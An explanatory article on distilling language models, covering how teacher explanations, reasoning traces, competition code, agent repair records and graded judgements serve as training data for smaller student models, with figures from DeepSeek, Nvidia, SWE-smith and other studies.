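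*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with bare labels more directly. The teacher was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the students were much smaller T5 models. On one test, ANLI, the task is to judge whether a statement follows from a passage. A student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on it after training with explanations on 80% of the available examples, but struggled to match PaLM after training on all of them without explanations. In a version without human labels, a student 45 times smaller than PaLM beat it with half of the examples.

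These students learned to give the answer and to write the explanation as two separate tasks. In use they gave only the answer, so they had no written steps to work from, yet they still did better than students trained on labels. Splitting a hard problem into easier steps therefore can't be the only way explanations help. They may also help training eliminate rules that give the right labels for the wrong reasons, as in the theory of rivals.

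Each of these students learned a particular task, but Orca was meant to be a general assistant. In *Orca*, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, many of them written in response to instructions to explain. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored about as high as ChatGPT and more than twice as high as Vicuna, a student of the same size. On AGIEval, which consists of exam questions, it scored 42% higher than Vicuna but lower than ChatGPT.

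Orca is good evidence against the strongest reading of Gudibande and colleagues' critique, because a student that had copied only style would not have made these gains. It is weaker evidence that explanations help, because the comparison with Vicuna can't separate their effect from Orca's other advantages. Orca had far more training data than Vicuna, which was trained on about 70,000 shared conversations. Its questions came from a large collection of academic tasks, which resemble the tests more closely than ordinary conversations do.

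In a newer parity experiment, Joshi, Magen and colleagues varied only the order of the steps. They trained small transformers on 100-bit strings with correct running totals of the hidden bits, added either in the same order every time or in a random order for each example. With a fixed order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were hidden. With random orders, it grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits. The transformers eventually learned the task in both versions.

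The researchers also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a mixture of correct explanations from several sources can be infeasible to learn from even when each source alone would be easy. This is a worst case, and developers often train successfully on mixed data. Still, it suggests one advantage of using a single commercial model as the teacher, because its explanations probably vary less in method and format than solutions by many people. NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics solutions, draws on school exercises, olympiads and online forums, and its makers converted the material to a uniform step-by-step format.

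### Wrong and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the teacher actually reached its answer, but a student can learn from one that isn't. In the parity example, the teacher could find its answer by counting the ones in all ten positions at once, and only then write out running totals that it never used. The student would receive the same text as if the teacher had used them, and would learn just as much from it. The formula for I(ε) also depends only on the text of the steps.

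The steps need to be connected to the answer by a rule the student can learn. If a teacher has memorised an answer and surrounds it with plausible remarks, the student may learn to write similar remarks without getting better at finding answers.

The harm from incorrect steps depends on whether the mistakes are random. Joshi, Magen and colleagues analysed a parity teacher that makes a mistake at each step with a fixed probability and carries the wrong total forward. If that probability is 25%, the answer after ten steps is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than chance. But each change in the running total still matches the bit at the correct position 75% of the time, and bits at other positions only half the time. If the teacher always uses the same order, the student can find the correct positions by counting matches, and the number of examples needed still grows only with the logarithm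 of the string's length. Once the student has found all ten positions, it can compute parity without the teacher's mistakes.

Language models also make systematic mistakes. Altabaa and colleagues give the example of whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger, which earlier models might get wrong. If a teacher always reasons that 8.10 is larger because 10 is more than 9, all its explanations of such questions contain the same mistake, and collecting more of them reinforces it.

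There is some evidence that students can learn from imperfect explanations written by real models. Hsieh and colleagues replaced PaLM's explanations with ones from the smaller, 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These presumably contained more mistakes, but a 220-million-parameter student trained on them still did better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Filtering by the final answer

A developer who knows the correct answers can discard every explanation that ends in a wrong answer, as Ho and colleagues did. This takes little work because nobody has to read the steps. For code, a developer can run the program instead.

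The weakness of this method is that a wrong explanation can still end in the right answer. In parity, any even number of mistakes cancels out. The table shows what happens with ten steps if mistakes are independent:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Explanations kept | Kept explanations with at least one mistake | Share of wrong steps among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
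| 5% | 67% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 50% | 89% | 24.9% |

Filtering works well when the teacher rarely makes mistakes, but when the chance of a mistake is 25%, it discards half the data and leaves the rest almost as unreliable as before. It can also waste good material. When the chance of a mistake is 5%, it discards a third of the explanations, even though 97% of those have only one wrong step out of ten.

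Mistakes cancel out unusually easily when the answer is yes or no. Two mistakes in an arithmetic problem will seldom produce the right number. On a multiple-choice question with four options, though, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, whatever the reasoning. Filtering by the answer also keeps correct explanations that use incompatible methods, the kind of mixture that slowed learning in the parity experiment. Some developers therefore check more than correctness. According to Joshi, Magen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 developers used a model to score coding answers for both correctness and style.

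Filtering also shifts the training data towards easy questions. Teachers fail most often on hard ones, so fewer explanations of hard questions remain, although the student probably has the most to learn from them. A developer can compensate by asking the teacher a hard question repeatedly until it answers correctly, but each attempt is another chance for it to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

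## Reasoning traces as training data

An explanation gives the steps from the question to the answer. A reasoning trace also contains failed attempts, because the model writes it while still working out the answer.

Take an invented problem: which rectangles with whole-number sides have an area equal to their perimeter? A polished answer might be:

> Rewrite ab = 2a + 2b as (a − 2)(b − 2) = 4. Since 4 is 1 × 4 or 2 × 2, the rectangle is 3 by 6 or 4 by 4.

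The trace behind it might look like this:

> I'll start with a square. Then a² = 4a, so a = 4. But the sides don't have to be equal, so there may be others. If a = 3, then 3b = 6 + 2b, so b = 6, which also works. a = 5 gives b = 10/3, which isn't whole. a = 6 gives 3 by 6 again. I can't tell when to stop trying numbers, so I'll use algebra. ab − 2a − 2b = 0 doesn't factor, but adding 4 to both sides gives (a − 2)(b − 2) = 4. The factors are 1 and 4 or 2 and 2, which gives 3 by 6 or 4 by 4. Could both factors be negative? Then a side would be zero or less, so no. I'll check both answers. 3 by 6 has area 18 and perimeter 18, and 4 by 4 has area 16 and perimeter 16.

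The polished answer keeps only the factorisation and the result, and omits the special case that turned out to be incomplete, the numbers tried one at a time, the reason for switching to algebra and the final checks. A student trained on it has to predict the factorisation straight after the question, although nothing in the question suggests adding 4 to both sides. In the trace, adding 4 comes after an equation that doesn't factor, so the step is easier to predict and presumably easier to reuse on other problems.

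Unlike a finished solution, a trace also contains the teacher's mistakes and the text that corrected them. These give the student examples of how to recover when it makes a mistake while generating text on its own.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the solutions people write for training often leave out reflection and verification. One of its published training examples contains both a reasoning trace and a polished solution to the same competition problem. In the trace, the model reaches a formula, notes that it looks too simple and goes back over its steps. It later works out why one of two possible factorisations fails, and finally checks its answer, 12, by substitution. The polished solution gives the same derivation but omits the review, the reason for rejecting that factorisation and the final check.

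Training on traces also has drawbacks. The loss gives a dead end the same weight as a good step, so the student learns to write dead ends as well. It also learns to write at length. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek's R1 model generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write a separate trace, used an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Whoever runs a student that reasons like R1 has to pay for the extra tokens in every answer.

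### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Software rewarded correct final answers and the required layout. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer during training and included more checks and alternative approaches, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, starting with thousands of readable traces.

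An intermediate version of R1 then wrote the reasoning examples for the students. It answered each question several times. DeepSeek kept only the correct responses and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

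DeepSeek fine-tuned six models from the openly available Qwen and Llama families on this set and did not use reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows five of them, next to a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead. MATH-500 is another mathematics test, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All figures are percentages of problems solved on a single attempt.

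| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
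| *Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only* | *47.0* | *91.6* | *55.0* | *40.2* |
| *Finished R1* | *79.8* | *97.3* | *71.5* | *65.9* |

The most informative comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other, trained on R1's output, scored 72.6%. The gap was 17 points in programming but less than 3 on MATH-500, where both models scored near the maximum.

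Part of the reason is probably that a weaker model seldom produces a successful attempt it can learn from. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it sampled 16 attempts at each question and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training made attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 fail, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 85% of the time for a problem that the model solves on 1% of its attempts. A teacher's trace gives the model a successful attempt to learn from even when it produces none itself.

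The size of the gap depends on the circumstances. DeepSeek tested one reinforcement learning method on that base model and left out the cost of training R1. An outsider who buys R1's answers doesn't pay that cost, so the comparison is more relevant to unauthorised distillation than to the overall efficiency of the two methods. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning have given conflicting results, which makes it hard to tell what makes a frontier model's traces valuable.

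Distillation may also have become less important relative to reinforcement learning since early 2025. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning then accounted for a much larger share of the improvement over the base model. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. A company with enough computing power can evidently do without a teacher's traces, though they remain a shortcut for companies with less.

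### Why a thousand examples can be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 examples for *s1* and selected 1,000 for training, about 1/800 of the number DeepSeek used. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), they chose difficult questions from a range of subjects, judging difficulty by model performance and trace length. The survey cites *s1* as evidence that plain supervised fine-tuning on such data can get a model to reason at length.

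*m1* (2025) reused the same training settings for medical questions. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took minutes on eight graphics processors, and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model took a few hours on 16. Neither model had any reinforcement learning.

At the average length of DeepSeek's examples, 1,000 traces would hold about 5.4 million tokens, which is too little text to teach a model mathematics or medicine from scratch. The student must already have most of the knowledge from pre-training. It mainly learns from the traces how to use that knowledge, by continuing to work on a hard problem, checking a result before relying on it, and trying something else when an approach fails.

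These habits can make a large difference. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the student gets each one right 80% of the time, so it solves the problem 33% of the time. If it learns to check its steps and repair half its mistakes, it gets each step right 90% of the time and solves the problem 59% of the time, without learning any new mathematics.

Reasoning habits such as checking recur throughout the traces, so a student model can learn them as quickly as the models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 learned its style. If each trace contains ten checks, 1,000 traces contain 10,000 examples of checking. Checking can change the answer and make it more accurate, which a stylistic habit like ending with a summary doesn't do.

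DeepSeek's own training provides some evidence that the ability was already within reach of the pre-trained model. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME 2024 and improved by more than 60 points without any worked examples after pre-training. The first intermediate version of R1, which started from the same base model and learned from the initial thousands of readable traces, scored 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's final score but far above its starting score. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

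However, the base model's pre-training data may have helped. DeepSeek acknowledges that the data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it exposed the model to a good deal of reasoning. To test whether reinforcement learning works without such exposure, the company also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first commercial reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's output scored 55.5%, but DeepSeek doesn't present this as a controlled comparison with the Qwen2-Math result, so the difference gives only a rough idea of what traces add.

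LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The survey describes a comparison in which LoRA did nearly as well as full fine-tuning at teaching long reasoning. If so small an adjustment is enough, this too suggests that the student already had the underlying skills. The survey also cites a contrary finding that models can't learn to correct themselves through LoRA, but the experiments behind it used only artificial data and a small version of GPT-2.

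A student may still have more to learn after 1,000 examples. Javaheri and colleagues' students learned to solve problems they had almost never solved before, which suggests that a teacher's text can teach more than habits. The developers of OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, treat the size of a training set and its composition as separate questions. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, a better composition gives more accuracy at a given size, and developers can choose the composition before they pay for a larger training run.

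### Structure and content

If a few traces mainly teach habits, errors in their mathematics may hardly matter. Li and colleagues (2025) take roughly that position in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, subtitled "structure, not content, is what matters".

Structure here means how the steps follow from one another, including where the model checks its work or changes course. Suppose we changed the rectangle trace to give the area of a 3-by-6 rectangle as 17. If Li and colleagues are right, this should do a student little harm, because the text still has a guess, a search, a change of method and a check. Shuffling the original sentences should do much more harm, even though each would still be true, because the student would see algebra before the failed search that prompted it and checks before the results they test.

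The parity experiments with small transformers partly fit this view. A student could in theory find the hidden bits despite random mistakes in the running totals, but it needed far more examples when the order of steps varied. Random mistakes are a favourable case, though, because a student will learn a teacher's systematic mistakes along with its habits.

Developers mostly act as if content mattered. DeepSeek discarded incorrect responses, and Muennighoff and colleagues compared the effects of quantity, diversity and difficulty. Filtering for correctness is only weak evidence that correctness helps, because it is cheap and a cautious developer would do it anyway. The OpenThoughts team was more careful about this. It split the making of a data set into stages:

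1. Find collections of questions.
2. Decide which collections to combine.
3. Select the questions worth answering.
4. Have a teacher write traces for them.
5. Remove undesirable responses.

It tested each stage separately, including whether removing responses improved the student at all, and then compared different teachers. This is the right kind of test for the dispute, because a developer who changes the questions, the teacher and the filter together can't tell which change made the difference.

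Some of the disagreement comes from treating structure and difficulty as separate properties. R1 generates fewer than 100 tokens for a question such as 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for simple competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. A model seldom needs to backtrack or try a second method on an easy question, so the trace contains few examples of either. A developer who selects hard questions therefore also selects traces with more of this structure, even if the aim was to teach harder mathematics.

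*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to teach other models. Student models trained on its raw output did better on competition mathematics and graduate-level questions than students trained on traces that other developers had collected from far larger models and cleaned up. Its output also worked for students larger than itself. Evidently, the traces that help a large model find an answer are not always the ones another model learns most from. Other developers may therefore be able to reproduce some of what makes a provider's traces good training data without access to the provider's model.

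Whether a trace's structure or its content matters more probably also depends on the student model. A large model that has already seen a lot of mathematics can ignore a wrong number in a trace, and lacks only the habit of reasoning step by step. A student that doesn't know the material has to learn it from the traces, so errors in the content should matter more. An experiment on strong base models alone would therefore tend to make structure look more important.

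### What small students can't use

A small student may copy the habit of checking without being able to check. Let p be the student's accuracy before it reviews its work. Suppose the review corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

In an invented example, two student models each get 50% of their answers right before rechecking them. The first corrects 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, so its accuracy rises to 67.5%. The second corrects only 10% and spoils 15%, so its accuracy falls to 47.5%. This illustrates how the same text, "let me check that again", can help a capable student and harm a weak one.

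Long traces also require the student to keep track of results from thousands of tokens earlier and remember which of them it has since rejected. In the rectangle trace, a student that loses track might report only the 4-by-4 square, because that was the first solution to appear. A shorter trace has fewer rejected results to confuse with the correct ones, and the student can use its limited capacity for the steps that lead to the answer. The favorable theoretical results about imitating long answers assume a student that can represent its teacher exactly, which a student with limited capacity may not be able to do.

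The survey reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning traces and do better when trained on shorter ones. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, still gained something from long traces. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, but did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and programming. DeepSeek didn't report results for a student of that size trained on short solutions, so it's unclear whether shorter traces would have worked better.

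How much a student gains depends on its base model as well as its size. The survey finds large differences between base models, and DeepSeek's Llama student scored slightly lower than its Qwen student on AIME 2024 despite having more than twice as many parameters. What a model learned in pre-training probably accounts for much of the difference, as it does for the success of small data sets.

### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with visible output

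All these experiments used traces that the researchers could read, so they don't directly measure how much protection a provider gains by hiding its traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of that question. OpenAI wanted to know whether a student trained on a teacher's harmless work could acquire skills also useful in cyberattacks.

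Every training run started from the same pre-trained student. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. In the other version, it had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI compared the two versions after supervised fine-tuning and again after further reinforcement learning.

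The second comparison also varied the inference budget, the amount of computation a trained student may use on a problem. For a reasoning model, a larger budget mostly means it can generate more tokens before it has to answer.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a detailed press account, reports that the student with exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it led only at the largest computing budget tested, and the student trained on visible output did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the benchmarks as cybersecurity tests and reports the second result more loosely, saying the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets". O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*,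 calls the reinforcement learning "lightweight" but omits the budget condition, which makes the advantage of exact traces sound more general than it was.

The token budget could matter because the two students learned to reason at different lengths. A student that imitates exact traces probably writes more before it answers and runs out of tokens more often when the budget is small, while one that learned from summaries may answer sooner. Reinforcement learning would then let both students practice finding their own solutions, and the longer style would help only when the budget was large enough. OpenAI's results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

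In OpenAI's view, the results suggest that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. This is plausible for the attackers that concern it most, since someone trying to break into a valuable target may be willing to pay for the largest budget. A developer who wants a cheap general-purpose model has much less reason to go after the traces, because after reinforcement learning they would have done better with the visible output at every budget but the largest. Javaheri and colleagues also found that ordinary API output can serve as well as full traces once reinforcement learning follows, which again suggests that hiding the trace gives limited protection.

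The study is also OpenAI's own, and the company has a commercial interest in keeping its traces private. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment without them. Neither OKdiario nor Asianet Newsable gives the size of the differences, so readers can't judge whether the lead at the largest budget would grow with more computation or disappear with more reinforcement learning.

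## Code, tool calls and judgements as training data

Code is the easiest kind of teacher output to check in bulk, and developers have built some of their largest collections from it. A computer can run a program and compare its result with the correct one, but somebody has to check a written explanation step by step.

### From a solution to a training example

Turning a teacher's code into training data takes four steps:

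1. Collect programming problems that come with tests, meaning inputs paired with correct outputs.
2. Have the teacher write one or more solutions to each problem.
3. Run every solution on the test inputs.
4. Keep the solutions that pass, with any explanation or reasoning trace that came with them.

Suppose 60% of the teacher's solutions are right, and the tests pass all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, 600 right ones and 40 wrong ones pass, so about 94% of those kept are right. In general, if a share p of the solutions is right and a share w of the wrong ones passes, then

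share of kept solutions that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)w)

| Solutions that are right | Wrong solutions that pass | Solutions kept | Kept solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% | 18% |

The same tests are much less effective on hard problems. When only a tenth of the teacher's solutions are correct, even fairly strict tests let through nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones.

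It's easy to write a weak test without noticing. If the only test of the script that transposes a matrix uses the matrix with rows 1 2 and 2 5, a script that prints its input unchanged will pass, because that matrix is identical to its transpose. Only a matrix that isn't square can expose a script that confuses the number of rows with the number of columns.

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DeepSeek's R1 on real competition problems from CodeContests, a collection with public tests, private tests and extra tests generated from known correct solutions. R1's solutions passed the public tests 61.9% of the time, but passed all the tests only 26.2% of the time. If a developer had kept every solution that passed the public tests, more than half of those kept would have been wrong.

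### Students trained on competition code

Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia used R1 as the teacher for a much larger collection, with 736,712 Python solutions and their reasoning traces, covering 28,904 competition questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on it, without reinforcement learning. These students solved 51.3%, 59.4% and 61.8% of LiveCodeBench problems, respectively. DeepSeek's own Qwen students of the same sizes, which also learned from R1, solved 38.0%, 51.3% and 58.1% in the same test, and R1 itself solved 65.6%.

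Scores were still rising at the full size of the collection, and adding new, difficult questions produced the largest gains. The researchers accept that a small set of traces can induce reasoning, as *s1* found for mathematics, but conclude that the best results in coding need far more data.

To test filtering, they trained a 14-billion-parameter student on all 445,618 examples for which tests existed, and it scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench. Training on only the 151,251 examples that passed gave 47.0%. Training on an equal number that failed gave 52.3%, so the wrong solutions made better training data than the right ones.

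The researchers found that the failed solutions belonged to harder questions, which filtering tends to remove, and suggest that this is why training on them helped more. On CodeContests, the difference between the two sets was only 0.2 points. The experiment didn't compare right and wrong solutions to the same questions, so it doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. It does show that a developer can lose more by discarding hard questions than by keeping wrong answers to them.

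Four of the same researchers and a fifth co-author published a successor, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026). They collected 22,000 problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million traces, with more attempts at the harder problems. In some traces, the teacher improves an earlier solution. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

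They also checked the tests for each problem, requiring that known correct solutions receive the expected score and known wrong ones fail. A separate model then wrote more solutions, which exposed missing files and faulty test software that the known solutions had not caught.

The table gives results on LiveCodeBench Pro and on problems from two 2025 contests: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students and the ICPC finals for university teams. The IOI figures are percentages of the available points, and the others are percentages of problems solved on one attempt.

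| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| After training on the teacher's traces | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| *Teacher* | *55.3* | *65.8* | *69.5* |

Nearly all of the gain came from the teacher's text. Reinforcement learning without that text raised the untrained student's IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9%. That run lasted 30 steps and rewarded only solutions with full marks, so a longer run or partial credit might have raised it more. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the student trained on the teacher's text scored slightly higher than the teacher.

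The choice of teacher mattered too. Ficek and colleagues trained two versions of a much larger student, with 550 billion parameters, each on traces from a different teacher. The student reached 50.7% on IOI 2025 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher and 59.4% with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was the better of the two teachers at these problems and wrote shorter traces. The version trained on its traces was run on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, as an unofficial entry, and scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. That system used up to 760 GPUs to generate and select among many candidate programs, so distillation explains only part of its score.

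### Records of an agent at work

A competition problem can be solved with one short program, but most programming work consists of changes to existing software. A model does this work as an agent by issuing a tool call, reading the result and using it to choose the next step. An agent record is the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

In this invented example, an agent repairs a spreadsheet library:

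| What the agent has just seen | What it does next |
|---|---|
| A user's report that transposing a 2-by-3 table causes a crash | Searches the code for "transpose" |
| Three matches, one of them in the file that defines the function | Opens that file |
| A loop that uses the number of rows in place of the number of columns | Writes and runs a script that transposes a 2-by-3 table |
| The crash that the user reported | Corrects the loop |
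| Confirmation of the edit | Runs the script again, then the library's own tests |
| No crash, and every test passes | Submits the change and stops |

The finished repair is a single corrected line, which doesn't show how to find the fault. The record shows what prompted each action, so the student learns to search when it doesn't know where the fault is, reproduce a crash before editing, test after editing, and stop once the tests pass. In training, tool results usually serve only as context, as requests do.

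To collect such records, a developer needs many faulty programs with tests that can confirm a repair. Setting these up by hand is slow. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used language models and simple editing programs to insert bugs into 128 working Python projects, and kept every bug that made at least one existing test fail. A language model then wrote a bug report for each. This produced 50,137 tasks for about $1,360.

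Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts passed the tests. The researchers kept records of at most three successful attempts per task, because they had found that repeated records of easy tasks made student models worse. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder model on the remaining 5,016 records. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 other Python projects, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. The teacher scored 58.2% with the same agent software.

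One side experiment shows that students pick up the teacher's specific working habits. When a bug report included the test later used to check the repair, the teacher tended to skip writing a script to reproduce the bug. A student trained on records of that work tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on records with ordinary bug reports.

The main student had also learned fairly well when to stop: 60% of the runs it ended by itself were correct, compared with 63% for Claude. But it often got stuck in loops. More than a quarter of its runs had at least ten repeated actions in a row, typically opening one part of a file after another, compared with less than 4% of Claude's. This may be because records of successful runs rarely show how to get out of a loop.

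### Larger collections and a flawed benchmark

Several groups raised the scores in 2026. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes 32,000 tasks and 18,000 validated records. *SWE-Master* (2026) adds reinforcement learning that uses the results of running the code as feedback. The tasks in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) come from real software changes instead of artificial bugs. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) built the training data for *SERA* without using tests.

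| Source | Student | Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | Agent records | 40.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Agent records | 49.5%, or 54.2% with a longer context |
| *SWE-Lego* | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Agent records | 52.6% |
| *SWE-Master* | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | Agent records, then reinforcement learning | 61.4% |
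| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen 3, 30 billion | Agent records | 64.0%, up from 22.0% |

These scores can't be used to rank the collections, because the students, the agent software and the amount of text a student could read at once all differ. The base model alone can greatly change the result. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 on SWE-smith's records, it scored 25.6%, barely above its 24.4% without them.

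SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Faulty tests lower scores and earlier exposure raises them, so a figure such as 64% is a poor estimate of how often a student can repair real software. Comparisons between students with the same base model and agent software are more reliable, because the same faults affect both.

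### Do the records have to succeed?

Shen and colleagues made such a comparison. They told a teacher that there was a general kind of bug near a randomly chosen function, and let it make a change. The teacher described the change in writing, then tried to reproduce it from the description alone. Instead of using a test, the researchers measured what share of the lines in the original change also appeared in the second attempt.

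The researchers then trained students on records with different minimum shares of matching lines. With up to 7,400 records, a stricter minimum gave no significant benefit, and records with no matching lines worked about as well as perfect matches. They suggest that a failed attempt can still demonstrate how to navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit. In a run of 30 actions that ends with a wrong edit, most of the earlier actions may be good examples.

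*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes a harder test of this idea, with agents that work through a computer's command line. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 records of DeepSeek-V3.2 failing. It scored 20.6% after training on 8,100 of DeepSeek's successes, but only 15.4% with 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. An 8-billion-parameter student benefited much less from the failures, scoring 3.5% with them and 10.5% with DeepSeek's successes. Evidently, a stronger agent's records are not always better training data, which fits the finding that better teachers can be harder to imitate.

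Some records make better training data than others. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares ways of building records with the same teacher, student and agent software. Students trained on records built with its method scored up to 10.8 percentage points higher than students trained on records filtered only by tests, and cost about 15% less to run. Passing the tests is therefore a crude measure of a record's value, because filtering this way can discard useful work and keep a long, wandering run that happened to end well.

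Some developers keep both successful and unsuccessful records. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a collection with 8,488 successful and 3,165 unsuccessful records from Claude Opus 4.6, labelled by tests regardless of whether the agent claimed to have succeeded. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) proposes training first on a very large set of records made without running any code, then on a small set made by running code. Developers can also grade how the agent worked. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), selecting software-repair records with a list of desired behaviours gave significantly better results than selecting them by their final score.

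### Grades and preferences

A teacher can also provide training data by judging others' work. A verdict that one answer is better than another carries at most one bit of information, and a student trained to imitate such verdicts would learn to write verdicts.

A teacher's judgements are much more useful when they are about the student's own attempts. Suppose a student writes four solutions to a problem, and the teacher grades them 2, 3, 3 and 8 out of 10. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1-Zero then trains the student to favour the last solution, the only one graded above the average. The student learns from text it wrote itself, using only the teacher's grades. Grades can also distinguish between attempts that would all fail a pass/fail test.

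Preferences can do the same job. A developer can use many paired comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score s. The usual formula for the probability that the teacher prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Once trained, the reward model can score new attempts without the teacher.

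*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training a student model on a teacher model's judgements with training it to copy the teacher's answers, using competition mathematics. The teacher reads several of its own answers next to the student's attempts and writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. It then checks each attempt against the rubric, with no label showing which model wrote the attempt. The student's reward for an attempt is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

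In one of their examples, the task is to find every n for which n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is a multiple of 2024. No such n exists, because the expression is always odd and multiples of 2024 are even. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument that it is always odd. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. With a single overall grade, the two attempts scored close together, at 0.70 and 0.55. With the rubric, they scored 0.77 and 0.23, because the second attempt met only the criterion of stating a final answer.

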